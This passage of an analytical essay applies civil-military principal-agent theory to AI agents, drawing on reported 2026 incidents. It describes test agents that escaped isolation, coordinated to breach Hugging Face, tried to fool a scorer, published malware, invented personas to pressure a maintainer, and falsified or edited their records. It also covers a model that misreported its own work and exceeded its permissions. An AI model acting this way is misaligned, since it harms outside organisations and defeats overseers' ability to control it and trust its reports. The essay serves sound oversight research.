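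Public records are a poor substitute. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* covers the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, one of the most thoroughly investigated accidents with an automated weapon. It says the Patriot was the Navy's, but the Army operated it. It also says an operator fired, but by Hawley's account the system launched on its own. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defense systems, compares the Patriot cases with Iran Air 655 and the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. Such comparisons help identify causes, but a list of disasters cannot show how often crews caught the same error in time.

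The comparison with human-only units would do the most to change minds on both sides. It would have to match units doing the same job under similar conditions, since commanders may send the AI to the hardest sectors or keep it out of them. No such comparison is possible for ballistic missile defense, because people are too slow to do the job alone. An army could make the comparison for choosing targets from surveillance video, and could do so in exercises before a war.

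Outsiders would probably see little of the result. The Navy took almost a year to publish its investigation of the *Gettysburg* and blacked out many of its conclusions, even though everyone had survived and the pilot's account was already on social media.

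## Agency: do AI systems pursue ends their users did not set?

Accident records count mistakes, such as a crew taking a friendly jet for a missile. Some of the harm AI agents did in 2026 would not fit well in such a record. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, even though they often noted in their written reasoning that those computers were off limits. This raises the question of whose purposes the agents were serving.

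### What people mean by agency

Every AI agent has agency in the weakest sense, because it chooses its own steps. When a supply officer asks one why spare parts are late, for example, it decides which database to search first.

An AI system has more agency if it adopts a subgoal that nobody asked for. If an officer asks an agent about a depot whose records sit behind a login, the agent might go looking for a password. It would still be working on her question, but she never asked for a break-in and would have forbidden one. Such subgoals are likely to recur because access, information and computing power help with almost any task, a tendency the philosopher Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence.

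In the strongest sense, an agent has ends of its own. If a system with its own end of collecting passwords were asked to find missing parts, it would keep collecting passwords after it had found the parts, or search less well in order to collect them. Until the job is over, an observer may be unable to tell this system from one that collects passwords only to find the parts.

The electricity analogy weakens even if AI systems lack agency in the strongest sense. Electric current also takes paths that nobody intended, but physics fixes those paths, so an electrician can work out where the insulation must go. An AI agent stopped by a barrier can look for a way around it. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap, 1,200 independent attempts have about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one. If the agents share what they find, they can all use a gap that one of them discovers.

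AI agents that adopt their own subgoals weaken Horowitz's argument that the danger lies in the job people give a machine. The argument assumes that any harm comes from the job itself, but such an agent can do serious harm while carrying out a minor task.

### How Feaver explains military obedience

Armies have always depended on subordinates who choose how to carry out their tasks. This creates what economists call a principal-agent problem. The principal, who assigns the job, cannot watch everything the agent does to carry it out. The agent may also know things the principal doesn't, including what the agent really wants.

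The political scientist Peter Feaver applied this idea to elected leaders and the American military in *Armed Servants* (2003). He says that officers "shirk" when they do things their own way instead of the way civilians asked, however hard they work. Civilians can choose officers who share their aims, limit what officers may do without permission, watch them, and punish them. They can watch officers themselves or rely on journalists, rival services and other outsiders to raise an alarm.

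In a simplified version of Feaver's model, an officer obeys when

G < d × s × C

G is what he gains by doing things his own way, d is the chance that civilians find out, s is the chance that they then punish him, and C is what he would lose if punished. Suppose G is 10 and he would lose 100 if dismissed. If civilians would find out half the time and dismiss him in 40 percent of those cases, his expected loss is 20, so he obeys. If they would dismiss him in only 10 percent of those cases, his expected loss is 5, so he shirks.

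Feaver argues that American officers mostly obeyed civilian leaders during the Cold War partly because they expected to be punished if they didn't, as Harry Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 had shown. In the 1990s, he argues, officers shirked more because they disagreed with civilians more and expected less punishment.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task requires an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and that some of the tasks were impossible by the intended method.

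Agents that got stuck found they could leave notes for one another in a shared software store. From July 8 to July 13, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained control of some of its servers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry it worked on with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

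The agents attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But some had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified weakness, so they set out to fool it. METR had software classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The software found interest in the scorer in 97 cases and interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. It classified the scorer as the main motive in about 60 percent of cases and solutions or records in about 30 percent. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer.

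OpenAI's version of the test never made the check that the agents were worried about, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

The agents tried to fool the scorer in order to pass, and they broke into a company that might have information about how to do so. Nobody had asked them to do anything but pass, so this is good evidence that agents adopt subgoals their users did not set, including some they recognize as forbidden. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few agents refused to take part.

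There is also some evidence that agents pursue something closer to ends of their own. Agents that were running out of time volunteered for experiments that would ruin their own chance of passing but might help the others. At least one with plenty of time left did the same after other agents urged it to. An agent that cared only about its own task would not do this. However, many of the volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. OpenAI believes the habit of unauthorized cooperation grew out of training that rewarded agents for working together, so the agents may have been pursuing a training goal in a setting where it did not apply.

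The inquiry had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. They had too much material to read, so they relied on summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying but are not confident they would have. They also inferred motives from the agents' written reasoning, which may leave things out.

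### Breaches in other tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 runs. In six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems, affecting three organizations in total. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, they did.

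The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was inside a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet was real. It dismissed this concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the situation was staged. It published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model compromised one company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped. Newer models may behave better, but three cases are too few to show this, as Anthropic acknowledges.

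The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found worse behavior in a much smaller sample. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one hacking challenge across seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

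AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone, and it concludes that they did so to solve the challenge. Unlike Anthropic, it had given them internet access on purpose.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

All of these cases came from tests that asked a model to hack something. GPT-6.1 Astra is useful evidence because OpenAI was preparing it for ordinary work in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On September 28 the company said it would not release the model in October as planned. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately report what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized work without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model also tried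 to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness," or stopping before a task is done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles.

Armies know the trade-off between persistence and restraint. They want a lieutenant who finds another bridge when the enemy has blown up the first one, but who does not cross a neutral border to reach it. OpenAI's experience suggests that training a model to be more persistent can make it somewhat less restrained. The company has released few figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much less restrained the model was.

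### Which remedies carry over to software

Of the remedies, punishment transfers worst to AI systems. A model has no career to lose, so C in Feaver's formula is zero and any gain outweighs it. Switching an agent off may not deter it either, since some of the July agents knowingly took risks that could end their own runs. Nobody has shown that the prospect of retraining makes a model behave.

Rewards can shape AI systems' behavior, as they do officers', but they can backfire. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding success, and it found that an earlier training run had increasingly rewarded agents for undetected cheating, such as hunting for hidden files.

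Software should be easier to monitor than officers, because a computer can record every step. OpenAI had programs that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It calculates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A team at OpenAI had also noticed agents leaving messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not understand what that meant, a failure that more monitoring software would not have fixed.

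Software also creates new monitoring problems. In small trials, METR found that agents had falsified some of the recorded commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. When there is too much material for people to read, another AI system does the monitoring, and somebody then has to monitor that system.

Feaver's outside alarms did not work among the agents. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none did. The alarms that worked came from people, such as the maintainer who refused the malicious code and the staff of Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. In a war, the people in that position would often be the enemy, who would have no reason to raise an alarm.

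Limiting what an agent can access is the most promising remedy, because it works regardless of the agent's goals. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. But the July agents were also supposed to be isolated, and they got out through previously unknown flaws.

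Clear instructions constrain agents less than they should. AISI had not told its agents what they must not do on the internet, but OpenAI had clearly instructed its agents to use only the specified weakness, and they spent days trying to get around that restriction.

Feaver's theory also assumes that an officer knows who his superiors are. One of the July agents wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated that as authorization. If a headquarters used separate agents to plan, check fuel and send messages, it would need a reliable way to mark which messages carry a commander's authority.

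### Were these only accidents of testing?

Some people think the incidents show much less than the headlines suggested. On July 29, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had been completing a task and did not know they were hacking. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things." The testers had switched off safeguards, set some impossible tasks and, in Anthropic's case, misinformed the models about the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal and considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators even suspected a publicity stunt. None of these tests involved a military system.

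Much of this is right, but the claim that the agents did not know has not held up for OpenAI's agents. Four weeks after the Fortune article, METR published evidence that they often recognized the attack as out of scope. Bad test design does not explain all the misbehavior at AISI, since it occurred even when some agents had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. OpenAI itself called the July attack a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

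One of METR's investigators argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot. A reader replied that the system may have been trying very hard to finish its assigned task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This may well be true, but it should not reassure an army, because an agent in the field would also have an assigned objective. Some military objectives are impossible, and the officer who sets them may not know which.

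The dispute is mostly about the conditions a military agent would work under. A program that forecasts demand for spare parts would work much like a commercial product, with a fixed job and the usual safeguards. A military hacking agent would work under conditions closer to those in the tests. Its job would be to break into computer systems, it would need internet access, and its owner would want the developer's safeguards against hacking switched off because they would block the mission.

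The rates differ enormously between settings. If a force ran 10,000 agent tasks a day, it would see an unauthorized intrusion every two or three days at Anthropic's rate. At AISI's rate, about 800 runs a day would include some unauthorized action. Neither figure is a forecast, because the tests were unusual and the two groups counted different things.

### Military agents for planning and hacking

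Militaries have begun to use AI agents, though the public evidence is mostly contracts and announcements. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a set of agents to help staff at the American commands in the Pacific and Europe draft and compare plans. The company said the agents would work under human oversight. The AI Acceleration Strategy goes further with Agent Network, a project to develop agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

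*Forbes* reported in November 2025 that US Cyber Command had signed a contract worth up to $12.6 million with Twenty, a start-up that works on offensive hacking. Twenty had advertised for engineers to build groups of cooperating agents.

The most detailed account of a state using agents this way concerns China. In the same month, Anthropic said that hackers it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a target to attacking it. Beijing rejected the accusation. The account comes from one company with an interest in the subject, and it does not establish that the hackers were soldiers.

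Claude sometimes told those hackers it had obtained passwords, but the passwords didn't work. This is a small example of the problem Feaver describes, in which the person who approves the next step depends on the subordinate's report.

Few public rules limit such agents. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover planning or hacking agents, and Anthropic's contract allowed offensive hacking. Classified rules may be stricter, and commanders may be tightly controlling the agents they use, but outsiders cannot verify either.

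### How to tell whether an agent exceeded its orders

METR has urged AI companies to let independent researchers investigate incidents of this kind. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the researchers would ask under what conditions the incident occurred, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether specific training had reinforced the behavior. An inquiry into a military agent would have to answer the same questions and also rule out enemy interference as the cause.

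Suppose a commander orders an agent to map an enemy's air-defense network, and a hospital in a neutral country later finds that the agent broke into its server. Investigators would first need a record, fixed before the mission, of the exact order and the agent's permissions. If the order was to use any available route, the agent obeyed it, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the order.

If the order named only the enemy's network, investigators would next have to establish what the agent took the hospital's server to be. If it mistook the server for part of the air defenses, it made an error, as the Patriot's software did when it classified a British Tornado as a missile. If it noted that the server belonged to a hospital and went in anyway, it exceeded its orders. The difference may show up only in the agent's written reasoning, so the case would be harder to prove with a model that reveals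 less there, as GPT-6 Astra does. Investigators would also have to search everything the agent had read for a planted instruction, because an agent that followed one was serving the enemy's purpose and not its own.

All of this requires records that the agent cannot alter. The July agents repeatedly tried to edit their past records. METR saw no sign that they succeeded but could not rule it out.

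The strongest evidence would come from rerunning the same version of the agent through the same events, changing one thing at a time. If it stayed out of the hospital's network once the order expressly ruled out neutral networks, a clearer order would probably prevent a repeat. If it went in anyway, it was willing to break an order to finish the job. If it still went in when the enemy's network was open and the hospital's was of no use to the mission, investigators would have reason to suspect that it had ends of its own.

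METR could not run this experiment on the main model in the July attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. To run such experiments, a military that replaces its models every few months would have to keep a working copy of each version it had used.
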